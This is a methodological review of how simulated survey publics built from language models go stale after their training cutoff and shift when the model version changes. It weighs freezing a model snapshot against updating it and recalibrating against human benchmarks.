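# How simulated publics built from language models go out of date and change with the model version

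## How a language model stands in for a public, and why time matters

A simulated public is a set of answers produced by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model answers as many different people, and researchers pool the answers as if they came from a survey. Social scientists often call this a silicon sample. It is appealing because ordinary surveys cost more per interview than they used to and fewer people respond to them, as Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. According to Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, some companies now ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. The polling company Gallup is studying where simulated responses are reliable, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed simulating public deliberation to help decide what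 values AI systems should follow.

Public opinion changes, and AI companies replace their models every few months, but these changes are not necessarily connected. A model that stays the same may keep returning last year's opinions, an error known as staleness. Replacing the model may also change the numbers even when nobody has changed their mind, a problem called version instability.

### From survey records to a simulated share

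The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They started from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and turned each respondent's record into a few first-person sentences giving race, age, party, ideology, churchgoing and so on. Such a description is a persona. After it they placed an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted, and recorded the probability that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, would complete it with the Republican or the Democratic candidate's name. Averaging over all the personas gave a simulated vote share. In general form:

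q = Σ wᵢ · P(view | personaᵢ)

Here P(view | personaᵢ) is the probability that the model, speaking as persona i, gives that answer, and wᵢ is the persona's weight. The weights sum to one. Argyle and colleagues read the probabilities from the model, but in most later work researchers draw one answer per persona and count the answers.

The personas and weights do the job that sampling does in an ordinary poll. Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so a model with no persona mixes groups in the wrong proportions. Taking the personas from a representative survey corrects the proportions, but neither this nor weighting corrects errors in the answers the model gives for a particular group, such as young Republicans.

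Argyle and colleagues claimed that the model has "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the links between background, attitudes and behaviour inside it mirror those in human groups. They concluded that researchers studying US politics could confidently use a "silicon sample" of simulated respondents to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They did not claim that the model could reproduce any one individual. For the 2016 election, Trump's simulated vote share was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the survey's respondents.

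Current practice is more elaborate. For a test described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew built digital twins of several thousand members of its survey panel. A digital twin is a persona made from one real respondent's recorded answers and traits. Each profile held demographics, past votes and 71 further answers from a 2025 survey, plus a commentary that a second model wrote in the role of a social scientist. The main model then answered the questionnaire one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view, and Pew applied survey weights to the results.

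That detail is useful because demographics alone predict little. On a Taiwanese election survey, Ku and colleagues found that a statistical model using only demographic data got 47.0% of answers right, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A stronger statistical model that also used the respondent's answers to other questions reached 58.3%. The best language model, given those answers but no training on the survey, reached 52.1%.

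The method's accuracy varies across studies. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) put the average error of Pew's twins at 12 percentage points. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that both a quick and a slow way of sampling from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 diverged meaningfully from the human reference. Results have been better in market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 57 product surveys in which simulated answers reproduced the ranking of purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they take the same survey twice. Some of the variation comes from the researcher's decisions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined one of the original GPT-3 studies and found that the choice of model, its settings and the amount of persona detail alter the result.

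### What counts as the same model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and do not change afterwards. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text that its maker collected up to some date, the training cutoff, so it holds little or nothing about later events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Pew used, while Pew's surveys ran from January to April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* separately lists the date through which a model's knowledge is reliable, which for one model is five months before its training data ends. The last months before a cutoff are presumably thinly covered because people go on writing about any given month for years.

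The second stage, post-training, makes the model helpful, cautious and even-handed, but it also changes how the model plays other people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) followed one model family, OLMo-2, through its successive training stages. They told the model to answer at random in stated proportions and measured the gap between those proportions and the ones it produced, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The gap widened at every stage, from 0.236 before post-training to 0.442 at the end.

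*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used Pew questions about the economy to compare three models with and without post-training. When the models answered as individuals, the version without post-training came closer to the human answers in all three pairs. These versions shrank the differences between social groups to about 70% of their real size, whereas the post-trained versions roughly doubled them. So a company can change a simulated public through post-training, without adding newer documents to the training data.

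Users mostly reach these models over the internet, by name, and the same name can refer to different models over time. A snapshot is one fixed release of a model, usually with a date. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot without the user changing anything. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on 28 May 2026 and new snapshots behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so a researcher who polled through that name from June to November could have used four different models. The researcher could not have chosen a dated version instead, because OpenAI's *chat-latest* page lists none. Models with more specific names can change too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without changing its name.

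Pinning means always running the same snapshot with the same prompt and settings. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind each model ID stay fixed, but that the routing, safety filters and sampling code around them can change and occasionally shift behaviour slightly. Anyone with the hardware can download, store and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers who do this also control the surrounding software.

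A method can also become unusable when the models that support it are no longer available. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't return word probabilities or accept a custom randomness setting, so researchers can't use it to repeat the original GPT-3 vote study with the same method.

### Reading a change in the numbers

Some notation makes the two problems with time easier to keep apart. Let p(t) be the real share of people who hold a view at time t, and q(m) the share that version m of a model simulates. The error is

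b = q(m) − p(t)

Suppose a researcher runs a simulated survey at time 1 with version m₁ and again at time 2 with version m₂. Then

q(m₂) − q(m₁) = [p(t₂) − p(t₁)] + [b₂ − b₁]

In words, the apparent change equals the real change plus the change in the error.

If the model, personas and prompt stay the same, the simulated result does not change between surveys, apart from random variation, even if public opinion does. Any real change in opinion then shifts the simulation's error, b, by the same amount in the opposite direction. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports figures close to this case. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% both times, so the error grew from 9 points to 12.

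If the researcher had switched to a newer model in April and it had returned 41% (an invented figure), approval would appear to have fallen by five points. Approval might have dropped by five points with the error unchanged. It might equally have stayed the same while the new model's error was five points smaller, or dropped by three points, with the change of model accounting for the other two. The simulation gives only the sum of the change in approval and the change in error, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

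Running both versions on the same day would not show why they differ. Because q(m) does not depend on the date, the old model would again return 46% and the new one 41%, leaving the same five-point gap. Newer training text may have carried a real shift in opinion into the weights, or different post-training may have changed how the model plays Republicans, and the two causes look identical from outside the model.

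A human benchmark, meaning answers from real people to the same questions at a known date, can separate them. One benchmark fixes b at one date, and two are needed to measure how b has changed. But a researcher with two benchmarks for a question already knows how p has changed and does not need the simulation to estimate it. Human data therefore help a simulated public mainly where the error on questions people have answered helps predict the error on questions they have not.

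Adding more personas does not bring a simulated approval rating of 46% closer to the true figure of 37%. It only reduces the standard error, which for a share near 50% is √(0.25/n) with n independent answers. That is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 simulated answers and half a point with 10,000. With 10,000 personas, the 95% margin is therefore about one point either way, but the estimate is still nine points off. A random sample of about 30 real people has a standard error of roughly nine points, so on this question the 10,000 personas are about as accurate as 30 people.

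A rerun will vary even less than the half-point suggests. The formula treats each answer as an independent random draw, but when Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. If 57% of 10,000 personas never varied, the random error of a rerun would be at most about a third of a point. Close agreement between two runs of a pinned model is therefore easy to get and is no evidence that either run is right.

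### Old weights, old personas, old questions

The persona data and question wording behind a simulated public can go out of date, as the model can, and the three may date from different times. Pew's test combined a model with an August 2025 cutoff, persona data partly from a 2025 survey, and questions from the first months of 2026. If a respondent disliked a policy in 2025 but supported it by April 2026, the twin's profile still contained the old answer, and a newer model would have been given the same profile. The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same, since "the president" refers to someone else once a new president takes office.

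Updating one of these does not update the others, as in an early example from the GPT-3 study. The model's training text ended in 2019, but Argyle and colleagues also tested it on the 2020 election, using personas from the 2020 survey. Trump's share of the simulated vote rose from 43.2% in 2016 to 47.2% in 2020, while his share among the real respondents fell from 47.7% to 41.2%. In the notation above, the apparent change was +4.0 points, the real change −6.5, and the change in the error +10.5.

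The comparison does not isolate the effect of staleness. Two of the ten persona items were unavailable for 2020, the Democratic candidate was a different person, and the model had already missed by 4.5 points in 2016, well inside its training period. Still, the study's own measure of success, the person-by-person correlation between simulated and reported votes, rose from 0.92 to 0.94 over the same interval. A model can tell who votes Republican and who votes Democratic almost perfectly and still misjudge how the overall vote shifts, so a high correlation on old data gives little assurance about trends.

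A model's training text can also be newer than the survey it is checked against. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked models trained on text up to 2024–2025 against a survey from 2019. They leave open whether such models reproduce the opinions of one era or a blend of several, and whether good simulation will need continual updating.

### Default opinions and persona answers

Researchers also ask a model survey questions without assigning it a persona. The answers show the model's default opinions. Much of the published evidence on how models change comes from these tests, so it applies only indirectly to simulated publics.

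In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models, first on their own and then with an instruction or background detail that assigned the model to a group, such as Democrats. By default, the models' answers differed from those of the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and one post-trained OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Assigning a group brought most models' answers only modestly closer to that group's real answers.

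A model's default answers and its persona answers are therefore connected, but neither can be predicted from the other alone. If an update moves the default answers to the left, the model's conservative personas may also move left, stay where they were, or become more extreme as the model relies more on the label. Here q(m) always refers to persona answers. A measured shift in default opinions is a reason to check q(m) again, but its size doesn't determine how much q(m) has changed.

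A researcher can also skip the personas and ask the model what percentage of the public would choose each option. Jang and colleagues found this more accurate than pooling the personas' answers. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, the direct estimate differed from the real Pew results by 0.22, and the pooled personas by 0.46. The direct estimate can still go out of date because it comes from the same weights, with the same cutoff, and it can change with a new model version for reasons unrelated to the public.

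### Freezing, updating or asking

Anyone who wants to follow opinion over time with a simulated public must therefore choose between freezing the model and updating it. Freezing it risks making the results stale, because b then changes whenever real opinion does. An update may bring in newer opinion, but it can make the results unstable, because b can then also change for reasons inside the model.

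One response is to freeze the model version and treat its answers as a record with a date on it. Another is to update the model and recalibrate it against a human benchmark each time. A third is to ask people, which remains Pew's policy despite its experiments with digital twins. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

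## The case for freezing the model version

People who want to freeze the model treat a simulated public as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. If a researcher changes the model between two simulated surveys, a difference in the results may come from the new model rather than from what the researcher meant to test. Once the model is frozen, any difference beyond random variation must come from something the researcher changed on purpose, such as the wording of a question.

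Freezing the model version also keeps earlier comparisons with real people useful. Pew Research Center measured the accuracy of digital twins built on Claude Opus 4.6. Twins built on a later Claude model might do better or worse, and someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out. A researcher who stays with the tested model can keep citing the original comparison, and a critic can rerun it with different personas or wording.

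In 2023, the political scientist Arthur Spirling argued in *Nature* for using open models in science. In a 2024 working paper on replication, Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Spirling measured how much the results of language-model research vary. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) review that work in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* and put open-weight models at the centre of social science with language models. The measurements in the working paper and the review come from labelling texts, such as deciding whether a politician's tweet is uncivil. The argument also applies to simulated publics, because labelling and simulation both turn a model's answers into data, but the results may vary by a different amount.

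### Variation within one model and across models

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling separate two sources of error. Within-model variation is the difference between runs of the same model on the same material, and across-model variation is the difference between models or versions of a model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera link within-model variation to replicability, which it threatens because replicable research must give the same results with the same data, code and model. They link across-model variation to robustness, which it threatens because robust findings must hold under another reasonable choice of model, version or prompt.

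Suppose a model snapshot puts support for a policy at 52% on Monday and 44% on Friday, with the same personas and prompt and a sample too large for chance to explain the gap. The result is not replicable. If the snapshot returns 52% on both days but another company's model returns 35%, the result is replicable but not robust.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling reran the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months, and separately repeated one task many times. The results varied enough to change the statistical estimates based on them and their significance. Most of the models varied more from run to run than human crowd workers did, but an open-weights Llama model run on the researchers' own equipment varied less. Differences between monthly runs of a hosted model can reflect both random variation and changes the provider has made, and using a local copy rules out the provider's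 changes.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison set several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which would naturally vary less. They also think demanding identical output is unrealistic. They count a replication as successful if it falls within a margin fixed beforehand, such as two standard deviations of the original average. For a simulated public, that would mean running the whole survey several times and publishing the average and the spread.

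Freezing one model helps with replicability but doesn't change its disagreements with other models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend running several open-weight models from different developers. Agreement among those models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When pairs of models labelled tweets by members of Congress, both models were wrong on an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 13%.

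### Pinning, step by step

To pin a model, the researcher first requests a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, instead of an alias. Some undated names, such as Anthropic's claude-opus-5-5, always refer to the same weights too, so the researcher has to check the provider's documentation.

The provider's reply normally includes an identifier for the model that answered. Researchers who save it with every answer can later confirm that their requests reached the intended snapshot. The date belongs in the record too. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) list it among the minimum details to report, along with the model, the means of access, all settings and the full prompt.

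A complete prompt includes any standing instructions, the persona, the question, the order of the answer options and the required answer format. Its layout can affect the results as well as its wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. They described the same strategic player in prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. The rate of cooperation differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, while the same change of format moved another company's model by one point. The effect on a simulated public may be much smaller, because small differences can build up over a repeated game in a way they can't in a single survey question, but a persona's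 layout still needs to be saved along with its content.

Decoding settings control how the software turns the model's probabilities into an answer. At a low temperature the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and raising the temperature makes less probable answers more common. The researcher records the temperature, the limit on answer length, any random seed, the amount of reasoning allowed and the version of the provider's interface. The interface version matters because, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature or two related settings. A script that changes these settings needs an earlier version of the interface and one of the older Claude models.

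Next, the researcher stores every raw answer, including refusals and replies in the wrong format, before turning the answers into percentages. After the provider retires the model, other people can still reweight the personas or recode the stored answers, but they can't ask the model anything new. Software can keep such records automatically. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) built a program, described in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, that saves the full settings, random seeds and a log of the simulated people's actions for each run.

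With an open-weight model, the researcher also keeps a copy of the weights. The public copy can change or disappear, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends noting when and where the researcher downloaded it. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets others confirm they have the same file, because changing even one weight changes the code. The record should also give the hardware, the software versions and any quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), because all of these can affect the answers.

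### Why temperature zero and a seed are not enough

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next word and the answer should therefore stay the same. *Language Models as a Service* (2023) noted that answers vary even when the user has fixed every source of randomness they can control. Michaelov and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still don't offer fully deterministic output.

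One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's probabilities come from billions of such operations, and their order can change with the type of chip and the number of users' requests the provider processes together. If a persona is almost evenly split between "approve" and "disapprove", a tiny difference can change which answer is more probable. In a longer reply, one changed word also affects everything after it.

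When the temperature is above zero, the software uses random numbers to draw an answer. A seed fixes those numbers but not the probabilities, so the same random number can select a different answer if the probabilities shift slightly.

Nondeterminism also weakens a simple test for hidden updates. *Language Models as a Service* suggests giving the model a fixed set of prompts, storing a hash of the answers and comparing it with a hash of later answers. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the hash can change even when nobody has replaced the model. A safer test is to ask each question many times on both dates and compare the proportions of answers.

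### Hosted snapshots expire

Pinning a hosted model works only for as long as the provider runs it. Anthropic's page and the schedule published by OpenAI give these dates:

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
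| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

A snapshot that lasts 15 months allows five or six quarterly surveys, or two annual ones. That may be enough for a single project but not for following opinion over several years. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI states a minimum of six months for generally available models, although it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o. Models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data, such as survey records, shut down with the model they are built on. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

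The retirements directly affect research on simulated publics. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how often a persona repeats its answer, and that model shuts down in January 2027. Anthropic guarantees access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Pew used for its digital twins, only until 5 February 2027.

Researchers in other fields have already lost models they relied on. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that nearly a hundred papers had used, according to Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI*. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat a study that had used three models to summarise computer code. Only one of the three was still available, and its results did not reproduce.

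Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models public again at some point. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, and concedes that they limit research. Preserving the weights could allow a survey to be replicated later, but outside researchers can't repeat it until they have access to the model again.

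Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider would have to offer a choice of exact version, access to old versions for a reasonable period, and assurances that users can trust both. They know of no provider that does all this. Without it, they consider closed models suitable only in principle for measuring a model's behaviour.

### What open weights fix

A downloaded model has no shutdown date, and its owner can usually get identical output by keeping the hardware, software and grouping of requests the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the cost of renting suitable hardware at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models they tested, and found that models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often performed well at a reasonable price.

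The strongest closed models are better than anything a researcher can download, but general ability may matter less for simulating a public. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated answers to a US political survey with real respondents' answers. Party identification explained 3.2 times as much of the variation in answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, as it did among people. For OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 7.6 times. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while Qwen answered them one at a time. It still shows that a newer and more capable model can produce a less realistic public.

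*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that researchers who need a closed model also run an open one. Researchers can then still reproduce the open model's results after the provider withdraws the closed model, but those results can't replace the closed model's if the two differ.

### A pinned model can contradict itself

Even with the weights fixed, a simulated person may give different answers to the same question. Bang and colleagues tested this against a survey that asked people 14 questions on subjects such as climate policy and taxes, most of them again ten days later. Respondents' answers crossed the midpoint of a seven-point scale in 8.1% of cases, presumably in part because some people had changed their minds.

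The researchers then drew two independent answers from Qwen for each simulated person and question. Across seven existing ways of building or adjusting personas, the simulated respondents switched sides between draws in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate. The model, persona and question were the same for both draws, so a researcher who treated them as two waves of a panel survey would report a good deal of opinion change that had not happened.

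These switches can largely cancel out in the pooled result. If eight simulated people in a hundred move towards a policy and seven move away, support rises by only one point. A researcher who checks only the total can therefore conclude that pinning worked, even though any analysis of who changed their mind would be badly wrong. Fixing the seed on a local machine hides the problem, because the second run then repeats the first draw instead of making an independent one.

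Bang and colleagues reduced the rate to 7.4% by giving personas lasting differences and then making their answers more consistent. Besides the usual demographic and party details, each persona received a level of political engagement, priorities among six broad values, and statements of how its views on particular issues differed from those of people with similar politics. The researchers drew these traits at random rather than fitting them to real respondents. Highly engaged personas had no stated departures from the party line, while moderately engaged ones matched it on about 48% of issues and those with low engagement on about 19%.

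The second step, sharpening, raises the probability of answers that are already likely:

p′ ∝ p^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15

If a persona would approve with probability 0.6 and disapprove with probability 0.4, two independent answers from it differ 48% of the time. Sharpening changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, so the answers differ only about 12% of the time. Finally, the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match the totals from a separate group of real respondents, overall and within each party group. The method therefore still needs human data, but only published totals, not individual records.

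Neither of the first two steps is enough alone. Without sharpening, the consistency of the new personas on Qwen fell to 54% of the human level. Sharpening ordinary personas made their answers consistent, but nearly everyone in a party gave the same ones, which made the links between opinions on different issues less realistic.

The researchers chose the settings partly to match human consistency on half of this survey's respondents, so a good match on the other half is not very surprising. Two other surveys are a stronger test, because the researchers changed only the names of the issues for them. With Qwen, consistency was 90% of the human level in one and 106% in the other.

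The result depends on the model. On Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, nearly all types of persona switched sides less often than people, and the new method's personas did so in only 0.4% of cases. A frozen public can be too changeable or too rigid, and freezing the model version preserves either fault. Sharpening also requires access to the answer probabilities, which the interface to GPT-6.1 Sol did not provide, so this repair favours open-weight models.

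### Repeatable, but not correct or current

Pinning the model version fixes the simulated share, q(m), but doesn't affect the real share, p(t), so it can't make the two agree. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's results show that a measurement can be stable but poor. They had Gemma 4 classify political advertisements three times and scored its labels from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

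Several models can also give the same wrong answer. For the tweets from members of Congress, human labels showed Republicans as less uncivil than Democrats after controlling for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of model and prompt that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tried showed the opposite, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. A researcher could have pinned all of those models, replicated the result and found it robust, and still had the direction wrong.

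The thermometer comparison also fails over time. An unchanged thermometer can follow the temperature because it stays in contact with the air, but a frozen model gets no new information about the public after its training ends. Pew's digital twins, for example, missed the fall in President Trump's approval.

A frozen model still responds to changes in its input, so it is better suited to comparing two wordings of a question or two descriptions of a policy than to tracking opinion. Its responses also need checking against people's. When Bang and colleagues put short news-style messages before questions about government spending, the messages moved real people's answers on the topic concerned by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's ordinary personas. Their method reduced the effect to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four times the human response.

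## The case for updating the model and recalibrating it against people

Some researchers accept that models change, and would rather use the newest suitable one and check its answers against people each time. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle and colleagues argue that confining social science to a set of saved models would mean giving up newer ones whose training and abilities may suit the task better. They also question the value of archiving thousands of sets of weights that research teams never run again.

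### Validation at every use

Argyle and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers validate the model in every study that uses one. With a new statistical method, later users can usually cite an existing proof or demonstration. Argyle and colleagues think language models don't yet allow this, because success at one task does not imply success at another, even a similar one. If they are right, freezing a model preserves less than it seems to. Pew's comparison with real people covers only the questions Pew asked, so a researcher who uses the same model on a new subject needs a new comparison anyway.

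The researcher also has to decide what counts as success. A simulated public can match the share of people who approve of a policy but misstate the spread of answers, the link between education and approval, or the views of one small group. Argyle and colleagues point out that studies of silicon samples have used different measures of success and reached different conclusions. They want researchers to state, before they start, what quantity they are estimating and how accurate the estimate needs to be.

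They describe two ways to pre-register this (file the plan before the study begins). A researcher can first validate a particular combination of model, prompt and settings, then register that combination with the validation results. Or the researcher can register only the standard, and later show that whatever model the study used met it. The second way suits long projects, since the model can change partway through as long as its replacement meets the standard.

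A standard for tracking opinion has to limit the change in the error, b₂ − b₁, as well as its size. Suppose a monthly tracker allows an error of up to three points. The first model's result is three points too high and its replacement's is three points too low, so both pass. The tracker then shows a six-point fall in support although nobody has changed their mind. Checking the change in the error requires human answers from both dates.

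### Training on recent news

One way to keep a simulated public current is to train the model on newer material. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They further trained BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, on coronavirus news from a single outlet, such as Fox News or National Public Radio. The news came from the week before one of four Pew surveys in the spring of 2020.

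The researchers then turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was "[blank]" to address the outbreak. They divided the adapted model's probability for a word such as "necessary" by the original model's probability for it, to measure how far the week's news had shifted the model. These scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of each outlet's audience that gave that answer in the survey, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news.

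A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the survey answers. It also pools different questions, outlets and dates, so it does not directly test whether the model followed a change from one survey to the next. The scores were not percentages, so even this method needed people to calibrate the model. Chu and colleagues had to fit a regression to real survey results to predict the share of people giving an answer.

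### Training on survey answers

Survey answers reflect opinion more directly than news does. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked Americans about their opinions and behaviour since 1972. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, with each answer reduced to yes or no. Most of the questions were asked in only one or two years, and Kim and Lee wanted to fill in the missing years.

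In their system, the language model stays frozen and only turns the wording of a question into a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network learns similar lists for each respondent and each survey year, then combines all three to estimate the probability that the respondent would have said yes in that year. Researchers can therefore update the system with a new survey wave without changing the language model.

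Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding about a tenth of the question-year pairs and having it predict them. The predictions were within five percentage points of the real result 74% of the time. When the hidden year was later than any year in the system's data for that question, the average error was 4.9 points. Predictions eight or more years past the last known result were only slightly worse than predictions one year past it.

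This is weaker evidence of a cure for staleness than it sounds, because when the system predicted answers to a question in 2010, it still had other answers that the same people gave that year. It was filling a gap in a survey that real people had taken, and could not have produced a result for a year without a survey. Scrambling its information about the respondents hurt individual predictions much more than scrambling its information about the survey year, which made them barely worse.

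A simple trend line is also hard to beat. On questions with enough history to fit one, the best kind of line had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for Kim and Lee's system across all questions. The system was more useful for questions with only one earlier result, which isn't enough to fit a trend, and for gaps of three years or more, where its average error was 4.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the trend line. The two were practically level, at 4.5 and 4.4 points, on the questions where opinion moved most, which are also the ones where a stale model does most harm.

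Performance dropped sharply on questions the system had never seen in any year. Only 17.5% of predictions came within five points of the real figure. Past surveys help much more with updating answers to old questions than with predicting answers to new ones.

Kim and Lee also compared the GSS with similar questions from other polling organisations, and the results differed by an average of 11 points, partly because of differences in sampling and wording. Successive model versions therefore need to be validated against the same survey. A researcher who validates one version against the GSS and the next against another poll could mistake a difference between surveys for a difference between models.

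Other researchers change the language model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open-weight models on 3,229 Pew questions. For each question, they gave the model a group, such as people living in the South, and adjusted its weights to move its probability for each answer option towards the percentage of that group who chose it. They tested the models on other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the GSS.

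Suh and colleagues scored the results by measuring how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the simulated answers into the real ones. Training cut this distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternative method. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.153 to 0.096 on the Pew questions. Two samples of real people would differ by about 0.031, so a good deal of error remained. They estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much survey data to reach 0.07.

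In Suh and colleagues' results, training on the same survey data also made the choice of model matter less for accuracy. Before training, the four models' distances from the public on the Pew questions ranged from 0.138 to 0.173. Afterwards they ranged from 0.094 to 0.106, although the largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest. However, two models can be equally far from the public in different directions, so switching between them could still shift a measured trend. Suh and colleagues did not test whether their models follow opinion over time, and list this among the open questions.

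According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Kolluri and colleagues trained two open-weight models on about 2.9 million responses from social science experiments. The models' error in predicting the results of new experiments was 26 to 30% lower than GPT-4o's.

Matching people's answers one question at a time can still leave the simulated people unrealistic. Someone who reports high life satisfaction usually reports being happy too, but a model trained on separate questions can get both totals right but pair the answers wrongly. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model on single answers and another on complete questionnaires. They generated questionnaires with the second model and weighted them so that the totals matched the first model's estimates.

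On a European survey of values, in countries left out of the training, this method was exactly as accurate on single questions as ordinary training, but it matched the real consistency between related answers far more closely. On a standard measure of that consistency, where 1 means that related answers move together perfectly, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training. So a researcher who recalibrates a new model on totals alone can't assume that the links between its opinions are also right.

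### Putting dated information in the prompt

Training a model takes time and requires access to its weights. An easier way to update a simulated public is to describe recent events in the prompt. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate consumer confidence, which official surveys measure each month by asking households about their finances and the economy. For the United States, they simulated 5,000 households and gave each one economic figures and news available before that month's survey. They matched the information to each household's circumstances, so homeowners were told about mortgage rates and shareholders about the stock market.

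The most relevant test covers April to June 2026, the three months after the training cutoff that Zhang and colleagues give for the model. The simulated index missed the official one by 2.7 points on average, while the best of twelve conventional forecasting methods missed by 3.5. Three months are too few to establish much, but the result shows that a model can produce a plausible index for months its training data do not cover, if someone supplies the news.

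As well as using news, the method blended each month's simulated answers with the previous month's official index, which comes from interviews with real people. This blending is a form of recalibration. On a separate test period, the average error was 1.4 points for the full method, 2.5 without the blending and 3.4 without the dated information. Consumer confidence may also be an easy case, since it depends on published economic figures. Political views may respond less predictably, and web access did not correct simulated ratings of how favourably voters see candidates.

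Dated prompts can also make a model answer as if from an earlier time. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, told simulated households to answer as of a given month and ignore everything that happened later. They tested this by asking the households about major events. None showed knowledge of the attacks of 11 September 2001 when answering as of August 2001, and all did as of October. The share that showed knowledge of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy rose from 5% as of August 2008 to 98% as of October.

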